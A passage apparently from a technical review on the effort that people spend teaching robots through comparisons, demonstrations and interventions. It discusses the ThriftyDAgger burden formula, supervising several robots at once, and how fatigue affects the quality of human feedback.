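Marking the best part took the longest, and people rated it the hardest and most frustrating. People were less confident about their choices between two videos than about their own flights, and choosing took longer than flying the spacecraft. These times contradict the simple count used earlier, in which a full demonstration counts as 100 units and a comparison as two. The count may still be about right for a long task, but watching two short videos can easily take longer than playing one short game.

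The other 72 people judged captions for images. They also found marking the hardest, which here meant selecting the parts of an image that justified its caption. They preferred giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to writing captions themselves, whereas people in the landing game liked flying best. The kind of answer people prefer therefore depends on the task.

Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load by having people press a key whenever a circle turned pink. A slower reaction suggests that the main task takes more attention. In the landing game, people reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although they did not rate flying as significantly harder. In the caption task, they reacted fastest while marking, which they had rated the hardest. The researchers suggest that longer tasks gave people more chances to respond to the circle. A single measure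 of mental load could therefore give the wrong ranking.

Comparisons seem to be less physically demanding than guiding a robot by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports average NASA-TLX physical demand scores of 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for hand-guiding. It found no evidence that comparisons were more mentally demanding. The hand-guiding scores came from an earlier study, so differences between the studies may account for some of the gap.

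The person may also have to wait for each question. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* describes a method that combines demonstrations with comparisons. In a user test, the program took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so ten would take seven and a half minutes. Users thought the robot did its task better than one trained by IRL from demonstrations alone, but they did not rate the method as easier to use, and several complained about the delay.

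### The cost of an interruption

A person who has to stop cooking or writing to help a robot loses more time than the help itself takes. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, include this cost in their definition of the burden on the person:

$$B=C\,(L+I).$$

Here $C$ is the number of interventions, $L$ is the time lost switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the average length of an intervention. All times are in robot steps.

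Switching reduces the share of work that a partial demonstration saves. For the middle subtask of the 40-step route, a partial demonstration saves half the work of a full one if switching takes no steps, a third if it takes 20, and a fifth if it takes 60.

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger, an imitation learning method, on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The robot requests help in unfamiliar states and in states where it is likely to fail. They compared this method with HG-DAgger, in which the person watches all the time and decides when to step in. During training, the person intervened 0.88 times per successful episode with ThriftyDAgger and 1.49 times with HG-DAgger. But the interventions were longer with ThriftyDAgger, taking 43.6 steps per episode compared with 20.3 for HG-DAgger.

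ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden by the formula only if a switch takes more than about 38 steps. But the formula does not include watching, and HG-DAgger requires the person to watch the whole time. ThriftyDAgger's extra steps may also have been worthwhile, because the robot trained with it later succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger.

### One person and several robots

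In a second test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With three of the methods, they played a memory card game until a robot requested help, but with HG-DAgger they had to watch all three robots instead. The table shows averages for 350-step sessions. The values in the last column are calculated with the formula, assuming that each switch takes 20 steps.

| Method | Interventions | Steps controlling robots | Completed tasks | Card pairs found | Burden |
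|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | Did not play | 410 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 676 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 420 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 337 |

SafeDAgger requests help when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from the person's. LazyDAgger uses a similar rule but leaves the person in control for longer, which reduces the number of switches. People spent only 6% less time controlling robots with LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger, but they had less than half as many interruptions and reported less frustration and mental load. These results support counting interruptions separately from the time people spend in control.

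The formula gives HG-DAgger a slightly lower burden than LazyDAgger, even though HG-DAgger left people no time for the card game. People also found HG-DAgger more frustrating, which Hoque and colleagues suggest was because three robots are hard to watch at once. A method that relies on a person to notice failures will therefore be difficult to use with several robots, whether or not it uses subgoals.

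Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants spent 51% of the session controlling robots. If each additional robot needed as much help as the first three, one person could supervise at most five and would have almost no time for anything else. Robots would also have to wait when their requests overlapped. With three robots, each already spent an average of 26 steps idle.

HI-IRL might let one person supervise more robots, because a program can apply the time limit and the person can give the demonstrations later. If several robots share one reward, a single demonstration might also fix the same failure in all of them. No one seems to have tested either idea with people.

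### Tired people

Koppol and colleagues note that people who train machines get tired, make inconsistent judgements and tend to be too positive. But none of the studies above measured how the quality of people's answers changed over a long session. Several sensibly limited the work to avoid this problem. Koppol and colleagues asked only five questions of each kind and shortened the questionnaires. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, set a hard limit of 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue.

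A small fall in a person's accuracy could lead to many more unnecessary demonstrations. Suppose the robot makes 100 attempts at a subtask and fails 20 of them. A person who judges 95% of both successes and failures correctly notices 19 of the failures and wrongly rejects four successes. They then give 23 demonstrations, of which four are unnecessary. If tiredness reduces their accuracy to 80%, they notice 16 failures and wrongly reject 16 successes, so half of their 32 demonstrations are unnecessary.

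Practice may have the opposite effect. Vanc and colleagues found that when people repeated a demonstration, the later attempt was usually more direct and more reliable. People might therefore improve early in a long session and get worse later, and a single average would not show this change.

Adding random mistakes to a simulated expert does not solve this problem. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that it is too simple to model people as unbiased and roughly rational, as formulas like the one by Jeon and colleagues do. If a tired person's mistakes all lean the same way, for example towards approving everything, collecting more answers won't average them out.

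### Are failures easier to judge with subgoals?

Pan and colleagues write that dividing a task into subtasks will make it easier for people to evaluate the agent. They did not test this, because they used only a time limit to evaluate the agent in their experiments. Le and colleagues write that checking whether a robot has reached an elevator is "presumably much easier" than labelling its whole path, but they did not measure the difference.

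The landing game offers some indirect support, because people found it much easier to approve or reject a flight than to mark the best part of one. Finding where a long attempt went wrong is probably more like marking, and subgoals replace it with a yes-or-no question about each subtask. But a yes-or-no question about the whole attempt is also easy, so if the person only needs to know whether the robot finished, subgoals just add questions.

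The amount of work probably also depends on the subgoal. It is easy to see whether a robot has gone through a doorway, but harder to see whether a car has stopped at an angle from which it can still park. A person might have to watch the rest of the attempt to find out. To test whether dividing attempts at the subgoals reduces the work, researchers could show one group of people whole recorded attempts and another group the same attempts in parts. They could then compare how long each group took to find the failures and how many it missed.
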